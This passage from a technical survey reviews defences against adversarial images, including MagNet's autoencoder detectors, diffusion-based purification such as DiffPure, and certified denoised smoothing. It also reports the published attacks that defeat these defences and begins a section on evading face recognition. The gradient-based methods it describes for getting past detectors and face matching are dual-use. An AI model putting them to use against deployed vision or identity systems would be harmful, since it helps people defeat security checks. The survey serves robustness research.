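If the error exceeds a threshold, MagNet rejects the image. The choice of norm p affects which errors count most. An error of 0.5 in one pixel and an error of 0.005 in each of 100 pixels both have an L1 size of 0.5, but their L2 sizes are 0.5 and 0.05. The MNIST version uses one detector with each norm, and the CIFAR-10 version uses L1 only. Meng and Chen set the thresholds so that each of these detectors flags at most 0.1% of held-out normal images on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

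A faint perturbation may barely raise the reconstruction error. The CIFAR-10 version therefore also compares the classifier's outputs before and after the autoencoder, f(x) and f(ae(x)). This is the generic detector with an autoencoder as the transformation. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

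The divergence is 0 when the outputs are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69.

Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem with this comparison. When one logit is far above the rest, softmax gives that class a probability very close to 1, and it often does the same for the autoencoder's copy. The divergence is then tiny even if the logits have changed a lot. They fixed this by dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1:

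softmax(l)_i = exp(l_i/T) / Σ_j exp(l_j/T)

The next table shows the effect for an invented two-class classifier. The lead, given before and after the autoencoder, is the gap between the predicted class's logit and the other logit.

| Image | Lead | JSD, T = 1 | JSD, T = 10 | JSD, T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, network unsure | 3 → 2 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Untouched, network sure | 25 → 22 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
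| Weak attack | 2 → −6 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.0012 |
| Stronger attack | 30 → 10 | 0.00002 | 0.050 | 0.0073 |
| Very strong attack | 100 → 80 | below 10⁻³⁵ | 0.00006 | 0.0027 |

Without a temperature, the stronger attack scores far below an ordinary photograph that the network was unsure about, so no useful threshold could catch it. At T = 10, the attack scores over 50 times higher than either untouched image. The very strong attack still can't be detected at T = 10 but stands out at T = 40. The CIFAR-10 version therefore uses two divergence detectors, one at each temperature, each with a threshold set to flag at most 1% of normal images. In their experiments, Meng and Chen likewise found that low temperatures worked better on weak attacks and high temperatures on strong ones.

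If any detector fires, MagNet rejects the photograph. Otherwise the reformer, also an autoencoder, produces a cleaned copy, and the classifier labels that copy instead of the original. In the weak attack in the table, cleaning changes the sign of the lead, so the photograph would get the label "cat" again. In the stronger attack, "dog" still leads by 10 after cleaning, so MagNet can stop the attack only if a detector fires.

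Meng and Chen also considered a reformer that adds random noise, but it would disturb normal and adversarial images alike. In their MNIST examples, the attacker's perturbations had no visible pattern. The differences that remained after reforming followed the shape of the digit, which suggests that they came mostly from the autoencoder's imperfect copying.

### Results against attackers unaware of MagNet

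The main test used static, untargeted attacks. In the next table, MagNet's "accuracy" is again the share of adversarial images that it either flagged or labelled correctly. The column without a defence gives ordinary classification accuracy. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST setting | No defence | MagNet | CIFAR-10 setting | No defence | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | ε = 0.005 | 96.8% | 100% | ε = 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
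| FGSM, L∞ | ε = 0.010 | 91.1% | 100% | ε = 0.050 | 40.5% | 100% |
| Iterative, L∞ | ε = 0.005 | 95.2% | 100% | ε = 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative, L∞ | ε = 0.010 | 72.0% | 100% | ε = 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | ε = 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | ε = 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, L2 | ε = 1.0 | 76.6% | 100% | ε = 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | – | 19.1% | 99.4% | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
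| Carlini-Wagner L2 | – | 0% | 99.5% | – | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | – | 0% | 99.8% | – | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | – | 0% | 92.0% | – | 0% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% on nine of the ten attacks, but six of those attacks were too weak to be a serious test, since the undefended classifier still labelled 72% to 97% of their images correctly. The larger FGSM attack changed each pixel by 0.01, a thirtieth of the 0.3 limit that Xu and colleagues applied to MNIST in their work on feature squeezing. DeepFool and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks are more informative, and MagNet scored between 92.0% and 99.8% on them.

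The CIFAR-10 attacks did much more damage to the undefended network. MagNet's accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 100%, and it often scored higher against larger perturbations. Doubling the size of the iterative L2 attack raised its score from 76.3% to 83.3%. Against FGSM, MagNet scored higher than the classifier's 90.6% accuracy on clean photographs, which is plausible only because rejected images count as successes. The table doesn't separate rejections from corrections, so it gives no detection rate.

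A normal image that MagNet rejects counts as an error. On normal images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 loss, which Meng and Chen call small, means that nearly four more photographs in every hundred get a wrong label or a false alarm. In a later experiment, passing clean photographs through similar autoencoders with no detectors gave about 89.0% accuracy. If the same holds here, denoising accounts for somewhat less than half the CIFAR-10 loss and false alarms for most of the rest.

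### Why middling attacks get through

The confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack is the margin in logits by which the wrong class must lead. Meng and Chen varied it from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and found that MagNet's reformer and detectors complement each other. The reformer usually corrects low-confidence examples, which lie close to the manifold. A high-confidence example needs a larger perturbation, which raises the reconstruction error enough for a detector to reject it.

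At confidence levels between these extremes, accuracy dips because the perturbation is too strong for the reformer but too faint for the detectors. Meng and Chen describe this dip as a window of opportunity for the attacker, but they report that MagNet's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on MNIST.

Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) retrained MagNet in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* and found a much deeper dip in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.1% at confidence 0, 48.0% at 20 and 97.3% at 80. On MNIST, its lowest accuracy was 90.0%, at confidence 15. An attacker who doesn't know about MagNet could therefore get about half of the CIFAR-10 images past it by choosing a moderate confidence. Stronger attacks also beat feature squeezing, but unlike MagNet's, its detection didn't recover as attack strength increased further.

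### Attacks that concentrate the perturbation

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested the same retrained defence against a different static attack, the elastic-net attack. It extends the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack by also penalising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This leaves unimportant pixels unchanged and concentrates the perturbation on those that matter most to the classifier. Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset at a range of confidence settings. The table gives the highest success rate for each attack and the average size of the successful perturbations.

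| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST L2 size | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 10% | 1.48 | 52% | 0.13 |
| Elastic-net | 90.2% | 2.80 | 79.8% | 0.81 |

The elastic-net perturbations are about twice as large in the L2 norm on MNIST and six times as large on CIFAR-10, so this doesn't compare perturbations of equal size. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though. The Carlini-Wagner attack also made larger changes at higher confidence settings, but MagNet then caught more of its images. How the perturbation is spread over the pixels also seems to matter. Meng and Chen's own results suggest this too, since the L0 attack, which changes few pixels, gave MagNet its lowest score on MNIST and its second lowest on CIFAR-10.

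The L1 sizes that Lu and colleagues report are harder to use. On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 3.68 for the Carlini-Wagner attack to 2.88 for the elastic-net attack, as intended. On MNIST, they report an L1 size of 0.43 and an L2 size of 2.80. This is impossible if both use the same scale, because the sum of absolute changes (L1) can't be smaller than the Euclidean size (L2).

Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, with advice from Meng. They added divergence detectors to the MNIST version, which had none, and raised the number of filters in each hidden layer of the autoencoders from 3 to 256.

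| MagNet on MNIST | Accuracy on normal images | Highest elastic-net success |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| With two divergence detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| With 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| With both | 97.55% | 66.3% |

Comparing the classifier's outputs helped considerably but lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.4 points. The larger autoencoder improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner but made it slightly worse against the elastic-net attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised that attack's success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. A more capable autoencoder copies normal images better, but it may also copy a concentrated perturbation better. Training the autoencoders to minimise absolute rather than squared error did not solve the problem.

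Hsu and colleagues added a detector based on mutual information, a measure of how much the classifier's output on the original image reveals about its output on the autoencoder's copy. A separate generator network estimates the mutual information. On MNIST, the detector raised MagNet's accuracy against one version of the elastic-net attack from 9.7% to 41.8% at confidence 15. On CIFAR-10, the gain was at most 3.8 points. Even on MNIST, an attacker who chose the best confidence setting would have succeeded on 67% of images, more than against the two ordinary divergence detectors. However, the mutual-information detector reduced accuracy on normal images less, by about half a point.

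Lu and colleagues say they could not reproduce the strong results in the MagNet paper. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also weaker, with 86.9% accuracy on clean photographs instead of 90.6%. Some of the dip, and some of the elastic-net attack's success, may therefore come from differences in training. The two papers share several authors and report the same figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so they are not independent checks of each other.

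*Provable Adversarial Detection* also reports low scores for MagNet in a more recent test. It measures how often MagNet correctly tells clean CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones, where guessing would score about 50%. MagNet reached 81.0% for PGD and 74.1% for AutoAttack, but only 56.7% for Carlini-Wagner and 44.7% for FGSM. With a vision transformer as the classifier, its F1 score was 0.02 or less on all six attacks tested. The test measures only detection and doesn't count labels the reformer corrects, which may explain part of the gap for Carlini-Wagner. This is less likely to explain the FGSM result, since rejections must have contributed to MagNet's near-perfect score on that attack in 2017. The researchers who ran the test were proposing a rival detector and may have tuned MagNet less carefully than their own method.

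### A denoiser and a classifier make one larger classifier

Meng and Chen's own point that a classifier and its defence form another classifier is easy to write out for MagNet. For an image that passes the detectors, the new classifier f′ computes

f′(x) = f(ae(x))

The autoencoder is a stack of ordinary network layers, and so is the classifier. Joining the output of one to the input of the other simply gives a deeper network. The chain rule gives the gradient of any class score s with respect to the original image:

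∇ₓ s(ae(x)) = J(x)ᵀ ∇s(ae(x))

Here ∇s is the gradient at the cleaned image, and the matrix J(x) describes how each pixel of that image changes with each pixel of the original. Anyone who has the two networks can compute both, so the gradient attacks described at the start work on f′ as they did on f. The detectors don't change this, because the reconstruction error and the divergence are also smooth functions of the image almost everywhere. However, the detectors add conditions that an adversarial image must meet, which may force a larger perturbation.

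The autoencoder could still protect the classifier if it removed every small perturbation, but its training doesn't ensure that. The training loss is an average over normal images, with random noise added on CIFAR-10. This average can be low even if there are rare directions in which a tiny change to the input produces a harmful change in the output, and a gradient search finds those directions.

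Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, saw this happen in a similar defence called APE-GAN. It cleans images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Their attack beat it every time, with the average L2 perturbation rising only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The cleaning network amplified the perturbation it was supposed to remove. It increased the images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8, and in some pictures it made faint lines introduced by the attack more pronounced.

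The same weakness appears on larger photographs. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested a trained denoiser placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. They ran ordinary PGD on the two networks together, changing no pixel by more than 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. The denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers unaware of it. Athalye and Carlini reply that many earlier schemes already offer this protection, and that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence.

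Researchers still propose defenses of this kind. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses a single-layer autoencoder to recover part of an object detector's performance under one type of artificial noise. It notes that the defense has not been tested against gradient-based attacks or attackers who know about the autoencoder.

### A random choice among eight autoencoders

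Since MagNet can't withstand an attacker who knows its parameters, Meng and Chen tried to hide which parameters were in use. They took the idea from cryptography, where a cipher's design can be public as long as the key stays secret. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. In what Meng and Chen call a graybox attack, the attacker knows the design, the training data and the training procedure, but not the trained parameters.

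The scheme only works if an image that fools one autoencoder usually fails against the others. To encourage this, they trained n autoencoders together with a loss that rewards differences between them:

L(x) = Σ_i MSE(x, ae_i(x)) − α Σ_i MSE(ae_i(x), m(x))

MSE is the mean squared error, and m(x) is the average of the n reconstructions. The first sum makes each autoencoder reproduce the image, while the second pushes their outputs apart. A larger α gives more diversity but worse reconstructions. The experiment on CIFAR-10 used eight autoencoders of the same design, with α = 0.2.

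For this test, Meng and Chen removed the detectors and used the reformer as the only defense, because the Carlini-Wagner attack as published could handle only a single network. They also kept the attack's confidence at 0, its weakest setting, since MagNet relies on its detectors to stop more confident examples.

| Autoencoder used by the defender | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| The one the attacker used | 0–0.1% |
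| A different one | 90.5–94.1% |
| Chosen at random from all eight | 80.3–81.7% |

The figure of about 81% follows from the other two rows. With eight autoencoders, the defender has a one-in-eight chance of picking the one the attacker prepared for, which scores 0%. The other seven score about 93%. A larger collection would bring the average closer to 93%, provided the attacker still prepared for only one.

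The random choice is also weak against an attacker who can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. If seven of the eight autoencoders lead to the right label for an attacked image, and MagNet draws a new autoencoder each time, it labels ten copies of the image correctly with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. Meng and Chen also suggest choosing one autoencoder per device or per session, which avoids this problem within that session. Lucas and colleagues did not test MagNet, but in the three randomised defences they studied, most of the robustness remained when they fixed the random choices.

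A more basic objection is that the attacker in Meng and Chen's test prepared for only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen argue that an attacker would have to mislead every autoencoder in the collection at once, and that this gets harder as the collection grows, but they did not measure how hard it is.

Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for images that fooled the whole collection, including the detectors, and then tested those images on a separate MagNet with 16 autoencoders they had not used in the search. The table gives the success rate and average L2 perturbation size over 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target.

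| Dataset | Defence | Success | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

An image that fools many autoencoders usually fools another one trained for the same task, because autoencoders trained on the same images learn much the same function. An attacker can train as many of them as needed. Autoencoders differ from secret keys in this respect, since knowing 32 keys to a good cipher doesn't help an attacker find the next one.

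MagNet still increased the attack's average perturbation by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, which Carlini and Wagner summarise as roughly 30%. They did not tune the search, so smaller perturbations probably exist. Even at 0.45, the CIFAR-10 perturbations were about the same size as those of the ordinary L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack in the feature squeezing experiments.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild MagNet for CIFAR-10 from the paper's description because the released code didn't cover that dataset. Their version may have been weaker than Meng and Chen's, given the trouble Lu and colleagues had reproducing the original results. But Carlini and Wagner had the original code for MNIST, where MagNet had looked almost perfect, and their attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

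## Denoising with diffusion models

MagNet's autoencoders learned to remove faint noise from images, whereas a diffusion model learns to remove noise of any strength, from light grain to pure static. Image generators use this ability to turn static into a new picture. A defence can use the same model to clean an image by adding enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then removing both.

### How the model learns to remove noise

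Each training example mixes a clean image x with random Gaussian noise z:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

The noise level t runs from 0 to 1. As it rises, α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades while the noise grows. The network n receives the noisy image and the level t, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction, an objective set out by Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*:

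L = E ‖z − n(x(t), t)‖²

To clean a noisy image, the model subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level until t reaches 0. The fresh noise makes two runs on the same image give slightly different results.

### DiffPure and the choice of noise level

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, which uses existing diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise to the received image using the formula above, up to a chosen level t*, then denoises the image and passes it to the classifier. It needs no adversarial examples for training and works with any classifier.

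The next table shows what different noise levels do to an image under the 1,000-step schedule that Lee and Kim describe. It compares the noise, measured relative to the faded picture in brightness levels out of 255, with a common perturbation budget.

| Noising steps | 1 − α | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 14 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 43 | 8 |
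| 300 | 0.61 | 158 | 8 |

After 30 steps, the noise is less than twice the size of the perturbation. After 300, it hides so much of the picture that the model may replace the object with a different one. DiffPure used 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. Going from 75 to 100 steps on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. With still more noise, accuracy under attack fell again. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes a method that sets the noise level separately for each image.

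The noise is larger than the perturbation at each pixel, but smaller than the perturbation across the whole image when both are measured along the perturbation's direction. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps. The perturbation then has an L2 norm of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Noise with a standard deviation of 43 per value has the same standard deviation along any single direction, so the perturbation is about ten times as large as the noise along its own direction. It is still present in the noisy image, and the defence depends on the denoiser not responding to it.

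Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are after 100 steps. They also prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound never guarantees that purification brings the image closer to the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that in practice purification seldom restores the original response, and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent shift.

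### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, using L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The adaptive attacker knew about the purifier and averaged over 20 of its random runs. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in per cent, alongside that of the best adversarially trained network in their comparison that used no extra training data.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean images | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
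|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 70.6 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 40.9 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2 | – | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.6 | – | 43.2 | 35.5 |

The static attack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to 0%, but had almost no effect with the purifier in place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the static attack is slightly higher than clean accuracy because it was measured on only 512 images, while clean accuracy was measured on the whole test set.

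These static results have held up better than the adaptive ones, which are now mainly of historical interest because the same defence had much lower accuracy in later tests with the same budgets.

### Why the early estimates were too high

An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the original image, but DiffPure runs the image through a large network about 100 times before classifying it. Storing every intermediate result to compute this gradient takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. The method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and errors in the gradient weaken the attack, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

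Lee and Kim computed gradients through a denoising process with fewer steps. In their tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 46.8% accuracy under a PGD attack that used these gradients, compared with 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) reports nearly the same accuracy, 45.8%, in a test with the full gradient.

Other purifiers had been tested with an even cruder approximation, BPDA, which usually computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. This works acceptably for blurring or JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the approximation points the attack in the wrong direction. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that steers the denoising towards the received image, had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA and 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack.

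Randomness also inflated the robustness estimates. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Much of the measured robustness therefore came from randomness making the attack less effective. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) similarly finds that these defences mostly evade effective attack directions and have little ability to remove perturbations.

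An attacker can average gradients over many random runs, but early tests used few because each run is slow. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identified another difficulty with averaging. Different runs of the purifier can have different weaknesses, so their gradients partly cancel. The paper's attack gives more weight to runs that share a weakness. DiffPure's average accuracy was 42.5% under this attack, compared with 52.7% under PGD.

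### Where robust accuracy stands

A random defence's failure rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and scored DiffPure in several ways. The next table compares the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A "copy" is one random purification of the attacked image.

| Test | What counts as correct | Accuracy under attack |
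|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One copy | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | One copy | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One copy | 48.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average over ten copies | 42.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten copies | 39.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | All ten copies | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten copies | 17.2% |

Kassis and colleagues present their one-copy result as a large improvement on a previous estimate of 62.1%, but Lee and Kim had already reported a lower figure. Kassis and colleagues used far fewer attack steps, so exact gradients may still be more efficient. The one-copy estimate has hardly changed since 2023, and most of the later decline comes from stricter scoring.

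The strictest score suits a login system, where an attacker can resubmit the same picture and needs to succeed only once. It should be compared with the same score without an attack, when only 76.6% of images got the right label in all ten copies, compared with 91.0% for an average copy. The score from Kassis and colleagues may be too harsh for ten submissions. They seem to have drawn ten new copies at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, which would give an image as many as 1,000 chances to be misclassified.

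Wang and colleagues' results also show that the protection varies from image to image. If every attacked image had the same 42.5% chance of a correct label in each copy, only about 0.02% of images would be labeled correctly ten times in a row. The actual figure was 22.7%, so some images are nearly always labeled correctly while many others are often mislabeled.

A majority vote changes the defence as well as the score, and multiplies the computation by the number of copies. On ImageNet, accuracy with a vote among eight copies was 29.7% for WideResNet-50-2 and 32.8% for DeiT-S. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% and 43.2%, respectively, for one copy.

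Purification can even weaken a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues found that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained network improved it, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite with a network that kept 60.0% accuracy under attack without DiffPure. With DiffPure, its average accuracy over ten copies of each image fell to 51.8%, and it classified all ten copies correctly for only 35.2% of images.

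### Steering the denoiser

As with MagNet, an attacker can follow gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. Kassis and colleagues argue that such an attack mainly exploits the denoiser. The denoiser's weights stay fixed, but the altered input steers each denoising step towards an image that the classifier misclassifies.

If they are right, special attacks on the intermediate steps should be unnecessary. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced such an attack to cope with the weak gradients, memory cost and randomness of purification. With exact gradients, DeiT-S had 42.2% accuracy under majority vote against this attack and 32.8% against the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were about equally effective against DiffPure.

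Newer purifiers have had similar problems. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the received image only as a guide. It reported about 92% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the code for computing the attack's gradients left out the guidance, which is the only path from the image to the output. When Kassis and colleagues included that path, accuracy was 26% to 28% with a vote among 128 copies.

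Majority voting helps less when the perturbation changes smoothly across neighbouring pixels, because added noise and denoising disrupt fine grain more than broad, gradual changes. Kassis and colleagues tested such perturbations, limiting them with a measure of visual similarity instead of an L∞ budget. DiffPure's accuracy under majority vote fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The figures for a budget of 8/255 still stand, because the attacker in this test could change individual pixels by more. The results show that protection against one kind of small change may not extend to another that a person would also overlook.

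*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a newer version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack. The paper's own purifier, which optimises the image using the diffusion model at several noise levels, was substantially more robust. However, the attack on it averaged over 20 random runs, compared with 128 in the CIFAR-10 tests by Kassis and colleagues, so a more thorough attack might succeed more often.

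### Using a diffusion model to detect attacks

A purifier can be used as a detector by making it the transformation T in the generic scheme. The static results give a rough idea of its detection rate. AutoAttack fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every test image, and purification restored the right label on 89.6% of them. A detector that flags changed labels would therefore catch at least 89.6% of these attacks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it would catch at least 67.0%.

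Randomness in the denoising can cause false alarms. The clean-image results from Wang and colleagues imply that at least 16% of untouched CIFAR-10 images received both right and wrong labels across ten copies. A detector that flagged any disagreement among the copies would falsely flag all of these. Comparing averaged probabilities would probably work better.

The adaptive attacks above do not measure this scheme's detection rate. They succeed if the purified copy gets a wrong label, whereas evading the detector requires the image to get the same wrong label before and after purification. This is harder to achieve, but an attacker can search for such images with the same gradients.

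EPS-AD, which a different group led by Zhang proposed in 2023, doesn't compare classifier outputs at all. It uses the score, the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable according to the diffusion model. Apart from a scale factor, this is the predicted noise with its sign reversed. A score at one noise level can be a poor guide, so EPS-AD adds noise at many levels and averages:

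EPS(x) = E_t [∇ log p_t(x(t))]

Here p_t is the distribution of natural images after noising to level t. The detector compares this expected perturbation score with the scores of a reference set of natural images, using a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. If the distance is too large, the detector flags the image.

Prediction inconsistency misses an attack when the classifier makes the same mistake on the original and transformed images. EPS-AD can still flag the attack if the image's score looks unnatural. However, it doesn't measure whether a perturbation affects the classifier, and an unusual but unaltered photograph might also have an unusual score. The score comes from the same kind of network that Kassis and colleagues found they could manipulate, so an adaptive attacker could also try to give an adversarial image an ordinary score.

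Attackers can also use diffusion models to make their changes look natural. Diff-PGD, for example, uses one to guide its search for a perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) states that images from such attacks are harder for current detectors to catch. Detectors that look for departures from natural images are the most vulnerable, because these attacks reduce the differences they measure.

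### Certifying a prediction with denoised smoothing

The accuracies so far depend on how good the attack was. Denoised randomised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues applied to diffusion models in 2022, instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, denoises each in a single step, classifies them, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then the label cannot change within an L2 radius of

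R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee covers every attacker, including one who knows the whole system. It applies to the vote over all possible noise, so the defender has to estimate p from a sample, with a small chance of error.

That estimate takes a lot of computation. The table shows the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence if every copy gets the same label, for σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

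| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

Ten noisy copies can certify only a tiny radius, even if the classifier gives them all the same label. With 10,000 copies, the defender runs the denoiser and the classifier 10,000 times each for one image. More noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also makes the object harder to recognise and the vote less decisive.

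None of these radii covers the budget used in the CIFAR-10 attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than twice the largest radius in the table. Kassis and colleagues similarly object that certificates require thousands of samples and don't cover changes that lie outside the radius but are still hard to see. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If an attacker has already moved the image well into the wrong class, the classifier may give all the copies the same wrong label, and the method will certify it.

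## Face recognition: what the transformations achieve on faces

Most face recognition systems have to recognise people whose photographs were not in their training data, so they can't choose from a fixed list of classes as an ImageNet network does. A detector that compares class probabilities therefore needs a different score to protect these systems.

### Matching a face to an enrolled one

A network F converts each face into a vector, called an embedding, and training places photographs of the same person close together. When someone enrols, the system stores the vector e of a reference photograph. It later compares a new image x with that vector, usually through the cosine of the angle between them:

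s(x) = F(x)·e / (‖F(x)‖ ‖e‖)

The similarity s runs from −1 to 1, and the system declares a match when s exceeds a threshold. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) uses a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace, a leading face recognition network of the time. At that threshold, ArcFace's false accept rate, the share of different-person pairs it accepts, is 0.1%. Its true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs it accepts, is 99.82% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection.

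Verification compares a face with one enrolled person, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Identification searches a gallery of enrolled people for the best match. Searching a gallery of 10,000 people at a false accept rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false matches, so identification needs a lower rate.

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, distinguish two aims of an attacker. In an evasion attack, the system fails to match a person with their own enrolled photograph. In an impersonation attack, it matches them with somebody else's. Deb and colleagues call evasion "obfuscation" and describe it as more effective and more widely used. Evasion is also geometrically easier, because the evader can move the image's feature vector in any direction away from that of their enrolled photograph, while the impersonator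 has to bring it close to a particular person's. Evasion roughly corresponds to an untargeted attack on a classifier, and impersonation to a targeted one.

### Inconsistency as a change in similarity

With an enrolled vector available, the generic detector can measure how far a transformation T moves the similarity:

d(x) = |s(x) − s(T(x))|

The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume a match value of 0.36 and a mild blur as the transformation.

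| Image | Compared with | Before blur | After blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | Own enrolled face | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Untouched photograph | A stranger's face | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Evasion attack | Own enrolled face | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Impersonation attack | The victim's face | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Untouched, poor light | Own enrolled face | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

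An alarm threshold of 0.20 would flag both attacks and none of the three untouched photographs. The detector should compare similarities rather than decisions, because blurring turns the match in the last row into a non-match even though the similarity barely changes.

The detector can also measure the angle between F(x) and F(T(x)), without using the enrolled vector e. This suits identification, where nobody has claimed an identity yet. It also detects shifts from F(x) to F(T(x)) that leave the similarity to e unchanged.

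Comparing an image with its blurred copy probably gives less protection against evasion than against impersonation. An adaptive impersonator would need the vectors of both to be close to the victim's, while an adaptive evader would only need both to be far from the evader's own vector, with about the same similarity to it. Many more vectors meet the evader's condition.

### Feature squeezing on faces

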